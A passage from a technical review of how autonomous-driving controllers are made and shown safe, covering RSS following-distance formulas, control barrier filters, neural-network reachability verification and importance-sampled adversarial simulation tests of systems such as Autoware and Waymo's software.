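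Wei and colleagues also added a human anchor to a policy after 100 billion steps of self-play with varied rewards. After another billion steps with the anchor, the average score rose from 66.8 to 69.9 on ordinary scenes but only from 58.5 to 58.7 on interactive ones. In log replay of the interactive scenes, it stayed at 55.7. Cornelisse and colleagues apply the anchor from the first step and for 20 times as long, so the two results can both be right.

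Cornelisse and Vinitsky proposed a more direct test in 2024, in which people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. The drivers could hesitate, insist on going first or misjudge what the policy will do. The later experiments with spiced self-play and SPACeR still used recorded or simulated traffic, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open how far their results carry over to real roads.

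## Mathematical guarantees and safety filters

A closed-loop test checks a controller only in the situations the test includes, and fatal crashes are so rare that few tests include any. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate at about one fatal crash per million hours of driving and assume that society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Checking a rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 mph, and any change to the planning software means starting again. A simulator could supply the miles, but someone would have to show that its simulated drivers react to each new policy as real drivers would.

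A mathematical proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including situations that were never tested. It can show how much distance a car needs, or that a safety filter (a layer that changes or replaces the policy's action when that action would break a safety condition) always keeps that distance. It can also show that a neural network never gives a dangerous command within a stated range of situations. All these proofs depend on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers, and some of those assumptions fail on real roads.

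### Keeping a safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It doesn't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can do nothing if one of them swerves into it. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: don't hit a car from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't take the right of way when nobody gives it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

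The rule about hitting a car from behind requires a minimum gap. Suppose the front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$ until it stops. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, needs a reaction time *ρ* and may still be accelerating at up to *a* during that time. It covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ before it reacts, and its speed is then $v_r + a\rho$. From there it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder. The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

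$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². It stops in 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The rear car takes 0.5 s to react and accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time, so it covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s before it brakes. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m, for a total of 65.4 m. The rear car therefore needs a gap of 40.4 m, or about two seconds at 20 m/s.

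Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes less hard. Once it is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap keeps shrinking and is smallest at the end.

RSS defines a gap below $d_{\min}$ as dangerous. Once the gap is dangerous, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during its reaction time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap is still just large enough for this response when it first becomes dangerous, so the rear car cannot hit the one in front. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous, so the guarantee covers a journey of any length.

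Two cars driving towards each other in one lane must both stop, so the gap between them must be at least the sum of their stopping distances. With the values above, and both cars braking at 4 m/s², this is 131 m. In denser traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and applies the strictest one. The computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of vehicles, rather than the number of their possible combinations.

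### A front car that brakes harder than assumed

The guarantee fails if the front car brakes harder than the maximum used in the formula. At 10 m/s², the front car stops in 20 m instead of 25 m. If the rear car starts with the 40.4 m gap and brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 5 m more than it has to stop, and it hits the front car at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h).

Developers can assume that the front car brakes harder, but the required gap then grows. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car in the example would need 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that assuming very high braking values makes a car so defensive that traffic cannot flow normally. They want regulators to set the values, which determine what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ for wet or icy roads, and for automated cars, which may react faster and brake harder than people. If the rear car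 could also count on braking at 8 m/s², it would need only 12.8 m, but it would have to confirm that the road offered enough grip.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic behind the RSS rules, points out that nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave. A driver who cuts into the gap ahead of a car can immediately make the situation dangerous. RSS then holds that driver responsible and still requires the car behind to brake, but the proof no longer rules out a collision.

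### Handing control to a simpler program

The RSS distance does not depend on how the policy works, so it can be used to supervise an unverified neural network. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to do this, called the simplex architecture. The main planner normally drives while a decision module checks the distance. If the gap becomes too small, the module hands control to a simple program that does the prescribed braking, and it returns control to the planner once the gap is safely above the minimum. The proof then has to cover only the decision module and the braking program, which are both much simpler than a neural network.

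*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) states the RSS rules in differential dynamic logic, a language for proving claims about programs that control moving objects. In its model, a car can drive freely while the distance is safe and must otherwise carry out an evasive manoeuvre. The software KeYmaera X can check the proofs, which rule out collisions along a lane between two cars travelling in the same or opposite directions.

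A safe following distance is not enough at intersections, where vehicles' paths cross. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) presents an algorithm that derives the conditions a car must meet for its safety at an intersection to be proved. In an experiment, one of these conditions was safe without being overly cautious. The proofs assume that all vehicles follow the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules, which human drivers do not always do.

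### Control barrier functions

The simplex architecture replaces the learned planner completely whenever the gap is too small. A control barrier function allows a gentler correction. It is a function *h* that gives every traffic situation a number, and the safe set consists of all situations where *h* is zero or more. The car stays in the safe set if it starts there and its actions always satisfy

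$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\lambda h$$

where *λ* is a positive constant. As Pereira, Exarchos and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Optimal Control Using Stochastic Barrier Functions and Deep Forward-Backward SDEs*, explain, the condition lets *h* fall more slowly the closer the car gets to the edge of the safe set. At the edge, where *h* is zero, it may not fall at all. They extend the condition to random disturbances, and tested it in simulation on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart and a simple car.

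Take a car at speed *v*, a distance *d* behind a stationary vehicle, with brakes that can deliver *b* = 5 m/s². A suitable barrier function is the distance left over after braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

Both *d* and *v* change as the car drives, and working out the rate of change of *h* turns the condition into a limit on the acceleration *a*:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\lambda h}{v} - 1\right)$$

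At 15 m/s the car needs 22.5 m to stop. If the obstacle is 30 m away, *h* is 7.5 m, and with *λ* = 1 per second the acceleration limit is −2.5 m/s². If the policy outputs 1 m/s², the filter replaces it with −2.5 m/s², but it leaves an output of −3 m/s² unchanged. At 45 m the limit would be 2.5 m/s², and at 22.5 m it would be −5 m/s², the car's full braking.

When the policy also steers, many combinations of steering and braking may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one closest to the policy's own action $u_{\text{policy}}$:

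$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{such that } u \text{ satisfies the condition}$$

A computer can solve this problem, usually in a simplified form, at every time step. The designer decides how much a change in steering counts compared with a change in braking.

### When no safe action is left

The filter can only work if some action satisfies the condition, and a badly chosen barrier can leave none. If the designer had used only the distance, *h* = *d*, the condition would become *v* ≤ *λd*. A car travelling at 15 m/s still meets this condition 15 m from the stationary vehicle, but to keep meeting it, the car would have to slow at 15 m/s², three times its maximum braking. The car needs 22.5 m to stop from that speed, so a crash is already unavoidable.

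The braking-distance barrier avoids this on a straight road, but there is no such simple formula for traffic at a roundabout. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compute the barrier by simulation instead. For each action it considers, their filter simulates every vehicle taking one more step and then braking to a standstill along its route. The barrier value is the smallest clearance in that simulation, minus a required 10 cm between vehicles or 2 cm to the lane edge. If the value is not negative, braking remains a safe option at the next step, because the filter has already checked it. The filter therefore always has a safe action available if it starts in a situation where braking would avoid a collision.

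Each vehicle runs its own filter after all vehicles have broadcast their positions, speeds and routes. For each pair, the method splits the permitted loss of clearance between the two vehicles, so that both can act at the same time without together exceeding the limit.

The filter was tested on ten deliberately undertrained policies. The simulations had 16 vehicles on a roundabout and 12 at an intersection, both copied from real roads in Aachen, Germany. Half the runs used a road layout the policy had not trained on. The table compares several filters, each tested in 60 one-minute runs. Collisions include contact with the lane edge, and a collision between two vehicles counts twice. A run loses the guarantee if, at any step, braking would no longer preserve the required clearances.

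| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to braking per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| One-step condition, exact vehicle outlines | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Accept the action or brake | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
| Braking prediction, clearance split in half | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Braking prediction, new split | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

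All the collisions with one-step filters followed a moment when no permitted action satisfied the condition. Looking ahead mattered more than describing the vehicles precisely, because a version that looked ahead but used simplified outlines also had no collisions. Braking whenever an action failed the check was just as safe, but it made the cars brake about 20 times as often.

The filter also took only 12.6 ms per decision on average, and the cars made a decision every 100 ms. A central filter that computed the actions of all vehicles together took more than 100 ms when there were 20 or more vehicles.

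The proof has limits that these simulations cannot reveal. It applies only to the bicycle model, which leaves out tyres, and only at the moments when the cars make decisions. At 50 km/h, a car moves 1.4 m between decisions. The filter also assumes that cars can brake at 6 m/s², which would stop a car travelling at 50 km/h in 16 m. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², the car would need 32 m, and the predicted clearance could disappear.

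### A roundabout without its human drivers

Xu and colleagues also compared their filtered policies with human drivers, using drone recordings of 1,264 vehicles that had driven a total of 115 km on the same roundabout. The policies had no collisions and a median travel time of 10.3 seconds, compared with 12.0 seconds for the human drivers.

The comparison does not test the policies among human drivers, because controlled cars replaced every person in the recordings. All the cars ran the same filter, and each had the positions and planned routes of the others, which let it enter gaps that people would not have taken. Human drivers had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.9 seconds away, while the policies had the same chance at 1.4 seconds. The filter has no rule about right of way, so cars on the roundabout sometimes had to brake for entering cars. In one case,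 the circulating car slowed from 8.8 m/s to about 3 m/s.

A human driver on the roundabout might not expect that and might brake too late. The guarantee would not apply, because it assumes every vehicle cooperates and communicates without delay. Xu and colleagues leave mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists to future work. Passengers might also object to the ride, since the median jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) was about four times that of the human drivers.

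### Barriers that a network learns

Writing a barrier function by hand becomes difficult when many vehicles with complicated movements interact. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained one neural network to serve as the barrier and another to control the vehicles. Each vehicle gets its own barrier value $h$, calculated from its state and those of its neighbours. The loss has a term for each property that a barrier must have:

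$$L = \sum_{\text{start}} \max(0,\ \gamma - h) + \sum_{\text{dangerous}} \max(0,\ \gamma + h) + \sum_{h \ge 0} \max\left(0,\ \gamma - \frac{dh}{dt} - \lambda h\right)$$

The first sum pushes *h* above zero in starting situations, and the second pushes it below zero when vehicles are too close. The third penalizes violations of the condition on *h*'s rate of change. The margin *γ* is 0.01. If the network gives a dangerous situation the value 0.2, the second sum adds 0.21 to the loss. If *h* is 0.5 in a safe situation but falling at 0.8 per second, and *λ* is 1, the third sum adds 0.31. Training can reduce this penalty by changing the barrier or by changing how the vehicles move. Another loss keeps the vehicles heading for their goals.

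Qin and colleagues proved that no vehicle becomes unsafe if all of them start safely and the learned barrier has these properties in every possible situation. Training cannot establish that the barrier does, because this loss, like the collision losses that researchers add to imitation learning, penalises only the situations it is computed on. The network can still violate the condition in a situation that training never produced. As a partial remedy, the program rechecks the condition while the vehicles are moving and adjusts any action that violates it until the violation disappears or the program reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

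Qin and colleagues trained with eight simulated ground robots or drones and tested with up to 1,024. The network can handle any number of neighbours because it keeps only the largest value of each feature it computes from them. With 32 vehicles, the method kept a high safety rate, while reinforcement learning with a penalty of −1 for dangerous situations did much worse. The safety rate is the average share of time that a vehicle keeps its distance, so it does not count collisions. The large ground-robot tests were no more crowded than the small ones, because the researchers enlarged the area as they added robots. They state that the method cannot guarantee that all vehicles are safe.

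Later work represents the vehicles as a graph that connects each vehicle to those nearby. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) trains a barrier and a policy together on such a graph. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024), in *GCBF+*, proved that a single graph barrier can ensure the safety of a team of any size, and they flew real drones that swapped positions and docked on a moving target. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (2025) brings graph barriers into reinforcement learning. Such barriers have scaled to more than a thousand vehicles, but Xu and colleagues note that nobody has verified the learned barriers in GCBF+. Like the theorem by Qin and colleagues, the GCBF+ theorem applies only to a valid barrier, and training produces a candidate that may not be valid.

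In *Model-Free Barrier Functions via Implicit Evading Maneuvers*, Squires, Konda and colleagues (2021) explain that a candidate barrier function makes the vehicle needlessly cautious if it underestimates the true safety margin, and may allow a dangerous action if it overestimates it. Training can bias the estimates downwards, which makes overestimates rarer but cannot rule them out, so the strict guarantee is lost.

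A barrier can also improve the policy itself. Xu and colleagues trained some policies with a reward based on their braking prediction and others with a reward based on time to collision. Without any filter, the policies trained with the braking reward collided 0.05 times per km on the road layout used in training, compared with 0.86 for the others. On the unfamiliar layout, the figures were 0.59 and 1.27, so even the policies trained with the braking reward still needed the filter there.

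In another experiment, the researchers continued training ten unsafe policies with the filter switched on and added a penalty each time it changed an action. No collisions occurred during this training. With the filter then switched off, the policies collided 0.04 times per km, down from 0.89 before the extra training.

### What a network can output

Formal verification analyzes the network itself and computes a range that contains its output for every input within given limits, rather than testing individual inputs.

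Suppose one unit in a network computes relu(2*x* + 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. If *x* lies between −2 and 2, then 2*x* + 1 lies between −3 and 5, so the output lies between 0 and 5. This result covers infinitely many inputs. Repeating the calculation unit by unit gives limits on the whole network's output.

The limits can be much too wide because the method does not track how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose the network next subtracts 2*x* from this output. The unit's range is 0 to 5 and the range of 2*x* is −4 to 4, so the calculation gives −4 to 9, but the true range is only 1 to 4. A tool using these limits could not prove that the result is always positive, although it is.

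Modern tools solve this by keeping formulas in *x* for as long as possible and by splitting difficult cases. For *x* below −0.5, the unit outputs zero, so the result is −2*x*, which lies between 1 and 4. For larger *x*, the unit outputs 2*x* + 1, and subtracting 2*x* leaves exactly 1. The true range is therefore 1 to 4. But splitting a unit doubles the number of cases, and a large network can have millions of units.

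### Five seconds behind a braking car

A driving controller works in closed loop, so the proof has to cover the network and the car together. The yearly ARCH competition for verification tools includes a neural adaptive cruise controller, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. According to *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022), this controller had been in every edition of the competition's neural-network category up to then. It was still included in 2025.

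In *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), the network has five layers of 20 units. It receives the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead, the difference between their speeds and two fixed settings, and it outputs an acceleration. The car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, between 79 and 100 m behind a car travelling at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The front car then brakes at about 2 m/s². For the next five seconds, the distance between them in metres must never fall below 10 + 1.4*v*, where *v* is the following car's speed in m/s. At 30 m/s, this minimum is 52 m.

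The proof uses reachability analysis, which starts with a box that contains all permitted starting positions and speeds. For each 0.1-second step, the tool calculates the range of accelerations that the network could command from anywhere in the box, and then a new box that contains every position and speed the cars could reach. If none of the 50 boxes contains a distance below the limit, the controller is safe for all those starts. The boxes are always slightly too large, and the excess can build up until the tool can no longer prove anything.

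Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, limits this growth by tracking how later positions depend on earlier ones and splitting boxes where necessary. It took half a second to prove the cruise controller safe. Four other tools took 10 to 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) had already applied interval bounds to an earlier version of this benchmark.

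The proof covers only five seconds of driving with one other vehicle, which never changes lanes. It does not apply if the car starts at 29 m/s or if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rate used in the RSS example.

Researchers can use differential dynamic logic to prove that a rule such as the RSS distance keeps the car safe for a journey of any length. They then need to check only that each decision by the network is an acceleration the rule permits. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this logic to neural control of a car.

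Verification also finds faults. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that the winning tool on an adaptive cruise control benchmark proved 34 properties and found counterexamples to 16 others. A counterexample is an input that violates the required property, so a developer can use it to repair the network or correct the requirement.

In 2026, tools could still fully verify only small systems. CLIPPER proved six of the eight ARCH tasks whose requirements hold. The largest of these systems, including the cruise controller, had six state variables (numbers such as position and speed that describe the system). The largest network among the proved tasks had 500 units and guided a simple car model to a target area over ten seconds. None of the six tools could prove the requirement for a quadrotor with 12 state variables. Even the small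 self-play policy by Cornelisse and colleagues takes 1,124 numbers as input, so a comparable proof for city driving is a long way off.

Cameras make safety harder to prove because nobody can write a formula for every image a street might produce. Akinwande and colleagues study an emergency braking system in which a second network generates the camera image from the distance to a stopped obstacle. An earlier study of the system, by Cai, Fan and Bak, divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and neither proved nor disproved safety for 3,868 of them. In some of those cells, drag alone would stop the car in time, so the network needs no analysis. For the others, even a complete proof would apply only to images the second network can generate, and a real camera may produce different ones.

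### A filter without a proof

Many systems use filters without mathematical guarantees, such as PlusAI's Guardrails and the speed rule in Gao and colleagues' version of openpilot. The automated cars in an experiment on Interstate 24 in Tennessee also had a safety layer.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, from October 2026, describes a more elaborate filter called CLRE. It works with VAD, a camera-based planner, without changing VAD's network. CLRE optimises VAD's planned path from eight starting points, such as braking, speeding up or moving sideways. It rejects any path that would bring the car within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position in the next three seconds, and the car follows the best remaining path. If none remains, the car follows the centre of its route.

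A forward radar also limits the speed, using a formula similar to the RSS formula for a stationary obstacle. If the radar detects something 30 m ahead that is getting closer, the limit is 13.5 m/s (48 km/h).

On 220 CARLA routes, CLRE lowered the collision rate from 8.19 to 5.62 per km and raised average route completion from 56% to 72%. In a smaller test on 36 routes, removing the check on predicted positions raised the number of collisions from 10 to 17 over almost the same distance. The check therefore helps, but the car still collided every 178 m on average in the larger test, which is far from safe even for routes that each contain a difficult scenario.

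The check can fail because it relies on VAD's own predictions of where other road users will go. If VAD predicts that a pedestrian will wait and the pedestrian steps out, CLRE may approve a path that leads to a collision. The system was also too slow for real driving, because VAD and CLRE together took about 232 ms per decision and the simulation required one every 50 ms.

### Errors in perception

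A proof that uses the distance to the car ahead assumes that the measured distance is correct. In the RSS example, suppose the sensors measure the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20 m/s. The formula then gives a gap of 35.1 m instead of 40.4 m, and the car could follow about 5 m too closely without breaking the rule. If the sensors miss the front car entirely, the rule won't require any gap.

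Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that developers can test perception separately, on recorded data, and should have at least two independent systems detect every object. If each system makes a dangerous error once in about 30,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. They therefore think around 100,000 hours of recordings could be enough, instead of a billion hours of driving. But the errors may not be independent. Heavy rain, for example, can impair a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, which makes the combined failure rate much higher.

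Radio communication can replace some sensing but introduces its own errors. Xu and colleagues' filter guarantees 10 cm of clearance between vehicles, but if a message arrives one time step late, a car at 50 km/h is already 1.4 m from its reported position. In CLRE, the radar provides some protection against perception errors because it does not rely on VAD's predictions, but it covers only what is in front of the car.

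### The cost of caution

A filter can also intervene when there is no danger. Squires and colleagues give two examples, each with two aircraft. In the first, the barrier function is calculated as if both aircraft will fly straight, so it classifies them as unsafe at any distance if they are pointing at each other, even when they have plenty of time to turn. In the second, it is calculated as if both will turn. When the aircraft are about to pass each other with ample room, this function can force a large detour that brings them closer together than they would have been without the filter.

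A similar intervention on a road could surprise the driver behind. As a remedy, Squires and colleagues propose learning the barrier from better evasive manoeuvres, which enlarges the set of situations that count as safe. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a precise filter need not slow traffic down. In their simulations with undertrained policies, 1.20 vehicles per second reached their destinations with the filter and 0.87 without it, because crashes no longer interrupted the journeys. That result depends on the cars having access to each other's routes.

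Caution limits a car more when it has to predict what other road users will do. The final version of CLRE checks its paths only against the most likely movement of each road user. Checking against every movement with a probability of at least 10% doubled the share of moments with no acceptable path, from 11.2% to 22.6%. Removing the term that rewards progress reduced collisions on the 36 test routes from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 58% of the average route instead of 75%.

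## Simulated tests designed to find failures

Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles, according to crash records used in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). A controller that crashed at the same rate would need about 10 million simulated miles to produce 30 crashes, and nearly all of those miles would be uneventful. Testers therefore change the simulated traffic so that dangerous situations come up more often. Some tests only look for ways a controller can fail, while others also estimate how often it would fail in ordinary traffic.

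### Cars that try to cause a crash

In adversarial search, a program controls the vehicles around the tested car and looks for movements that make the tested car crash. Feng, Sun and colleagues did this on a simulated three-lane motorway in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). A neural network drove the eight vehicles closest to the tested car. Every tenth of a second, it chose one of 33 actions for each vehicle: a left or right lane change, or one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². The network earned a reward of 20 if the tested car crashed within 400 m, and nothing otherwise.

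Eight vehicles with 33 actions each have about 1.4 trillion possible joint actions at every step, and very few of them lead to a crash. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, so Feng and colleagues discarded the 99.3% of steps that carried almost no risk of a crash within the next second or so. The network learned to cause crashes when trained on the remaining steps. Gigaflow's filter discards uneventful steps for a similar reason.

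In one of the crashes, a vehicle cut in front of the tested car, which swerved into the vehicle beside it. A developer can use this result, for example by checking whether the car could have braked instead. In another crash, one vehicle cut in from the right, a second moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right, boxing in the tested car. Real drivers almost never coordinate like that, and even a perfect driver might have been unable to avoid the crash.

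A search can also find failures that have little to do with collisions. *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a program that learned to fill the simulator with dense fog. The fog disabled the tested car's perception, and the car stopped in the middle of its drive.

One remedy is to penalise unlikely behaviour. In adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to automated cars in 2018, the search looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. In simplified form, it maximises

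$$R_{\text{crash}} + \lambda\sum_t \log p(u_t\mid s_t)$$

where $R_{\text{crash}}$ is the reward for a crash, $u_t$ is what the other road users do at moment *t*, and $p(u_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that real ones would do it in that situation. If a crash needs one movement with a probability of 0.001, the sum is −6.9. If it needs three such movements, the sum is −20.7, so the search prefers the simpler crash. Testers can also set the level of aggression directly. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* gives the attacking vehicles a difficulty factor, and at 0.2 they barely affect the tested car.

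A plausible crash may still be unavoidable. For their cut-in test, Liu and colleagues calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake in each case, and left out cases that needed harder braking than any human driver had managed in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. Because the limit comes from recorded human braking, it may also exclude a few crashes that an automated car with faster reactions could have prevented.

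### Importance sampling

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 100,000 ordinary trials, and a tester changes the traffic so that this happens once in 10. The cut-in is now 10,000 times as frequent, so each resulting crash counts as 0.0001 of a crash. If 1,000 test trials produce 50 such crashes, their weighted total is 0.005, and the estimated rate is 0.005/1,000, or 5 crashes per million trials. In unaltered traffic, the tester would have needed about 10 million trials to see 50 crashes.

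This method is called importance sampling. For *n* trials, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if trial *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The probability of everything the other vehicles did in that trial is $p(x_i)$ in natural traffic and $q(x_i)$ in the altered traffic. When a trial contains several altered decisions, their ratios multiply. Two movements that the test makes 100 times as frequent also give a weight of 0.0001. The weights take care of implausible crashes too, because a crash that almost never happens in natural traffic adds almost nothing to the estimate.

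The estimate is correct on average as long as the test can produce every crash that could happen in natural traffic. But a short test can easily miss a fault that it does not make more frequent. Suppose the car in the example also has a steering fault, unrelated to cut-ins, that causes 10 crashes in a million ordinary trials. The true rate is then 15 in a million. The 1,000 test trials have less than a 1% chance of including a crash from the steering fault, so the tester will almost certainly report about 5 in a million. If one does occur, it has a weight of 1.11 and raises the estimate to over 1,000 in a million.

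### Training the background traffic

Feng and colleagues trained a second network to control when the traffic became dangerous. All the vehicles normally drove according to a statistical model of recorded human driving in Michigan. At risky moments, a formula identified the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and its most dangerous manoeuvre. The network set the probability, between 0.001 and 0.999, that the vehicle would carry out that manoeuvre. In an earlier version, *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues used hand-written rules for this decision.

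Training penalised the network for crashes with a high weight, because a few of these can distort the estimated crash rate. The network could reduce the penalty by making important crashes more frequent, which lowers their weight, or by never producing the crashes that were hardest to evaluate. Avoiding those crashes would make the estimate too low, and it was too low when the network collected its own training data. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with a fixed 1% probability of a dangerous manoeuvre.

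The table shows how many tests it took to estimate a crash rate to within 30%. In natural traffic, that precision requires about 30 crashes.

| Road | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

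To check the weighting, the researchers also ran the 400-metre test 234 million times in natural traffic. The tested car crashed 37 times, a rate of 1.58 in 10 million. In the trained traffic, it crashed in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times as often, and weighting those results gave a crash rate that agreed with the natural one. Because the natural rate is based on only 37 crashes, the check could have missed an error of 10 or 20%. The same trained traffic also worked for a second driving model without retraining, and sped up testing by a factor of about 1,000.

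They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ that ran the open-source driving system Autoware. It drove alone on two Michigan test tracks, a 4 km motorway loop and the streets of the Mcity test facility, while a simulator sent it the positions of virtual cars by radio. The virtual cars reacted to the real car's movements. Reaching the 30% precision took 156 tests on the motorway and 117 at Mcity. They calculated that it would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic.

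These speed-ups of more than 100,000 times are larger than those in simulation, but the traffic was simpler. Even with trained traffic, the full human-driving model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university team, so Feng and colleagues replaced it with formulas that included a randomised version of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). The crash rates show that the method works with a real car's brakes and steering, but they do not estimate how often Autoware would crash on a public road. They also exclude perception errors, because the car received the other vehicles' positions directly.

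### Autoware at Mcity

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Feng's, published a fuller assessment of a newer Autoware version. They first tested 14 driving skills in simulation, with 33 to 99 cases per skill. Each case ran three times, and a single collision was enough to fail the skill. Autoware passed six skills and failed the eight listed in the table.

| Situation | Runs with a collision |
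|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing where there is no crosswalk | 79% |
| Oncoming vehicle moving into the car's lane | 71% |
| Another vehicle turning left | 56% |
| Another vehicle merging into a roundabout | 46% |
| Turning right | 32% |
| Merging into a roundabout | 7% |
| Another vehicle turning right | 3% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 3% |

A car that handles 97% of difficult left turns therefore gets the same failing result as one that hits most jaywalkers. A car can also pass without driving well. Autoware avoided every car that cut in, but overreacted in 81% of those cases.

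The researchers then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity among vehicles that occasionally attacked it. After weighting, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles (one crash every 535 km), about 1,000 times the human rate. *TeraSim* (2025) had earlier estimated 4.16 crashes per thousand miles, "about 2,000 times" the human rate. More than half of the drop in this ratio comes from the higher human rate used in the later paper, 3.00 crashes per million miles instead of 1.86.

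As with Gigaflow, the human figure leaves out many minor bumps. This omission cannot explain a 1,000-fold difference, but it would matter a lot for a controller close to human level.

In the simulated Mcity, the human-driven vehicles crashed 2.93 times per million miles when left to themselves, very close to the real rate. This shows that the traffic model reproduces how often people crash into each other, but not how they would react to a car that drives like Autoware. In one of its faults, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction on a green light because its prediction program ignored the red light facing a car on the cross street and predicted that the car would keep going.

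Another fault appeared only when a vehicle entering a small roundabout was in a particular position. Autoware planned a new path around it and then got stuck. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. Prepared scenarios would probably have missed it, since nobody would have thought to test that exact position.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, version 12.5.5, on the real track. Low robotic platforms carried a dummy car that turned left in front of the Tesla and a dummy child that crossed the road. The Tesla, which normally drove at 20 mph on that road, passed all ten cases using its own cameras. Ten passes are weak evidence, because a car that failed one case in five would still have about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row.

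### Would a careful driver have crashed?

Many of Autoware's simulated crashes happened when it had the right of way. On roundabouts, it reacted to aggressive vehicles only once they had entered its path, which was sometimes too late to stop. A tester can decide whether such a crash counts against the controller by putting a model of a good human driver in the same situation.

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit the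 Waymo vehicle from behind.

A set of fatal crashes includes only situations that the people involved failed to avoid, so the human success rate is zero because of how the cases were chosen. Most other drivers might have avoided many of these crashes too. In a 2022 follow-up study, Scanlon and colleagues therefore added a reference driver called NIEON (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict). It is never drunk, tired or distracted, and its response time depends on how quickly the situation departs from what a driver would expect. In a small set of the reconstructed crashes, NIEON in the responding role prevented 62.5% and Waymo's software prevented 75%. NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%, and Waymo's software reduced it by 93%.

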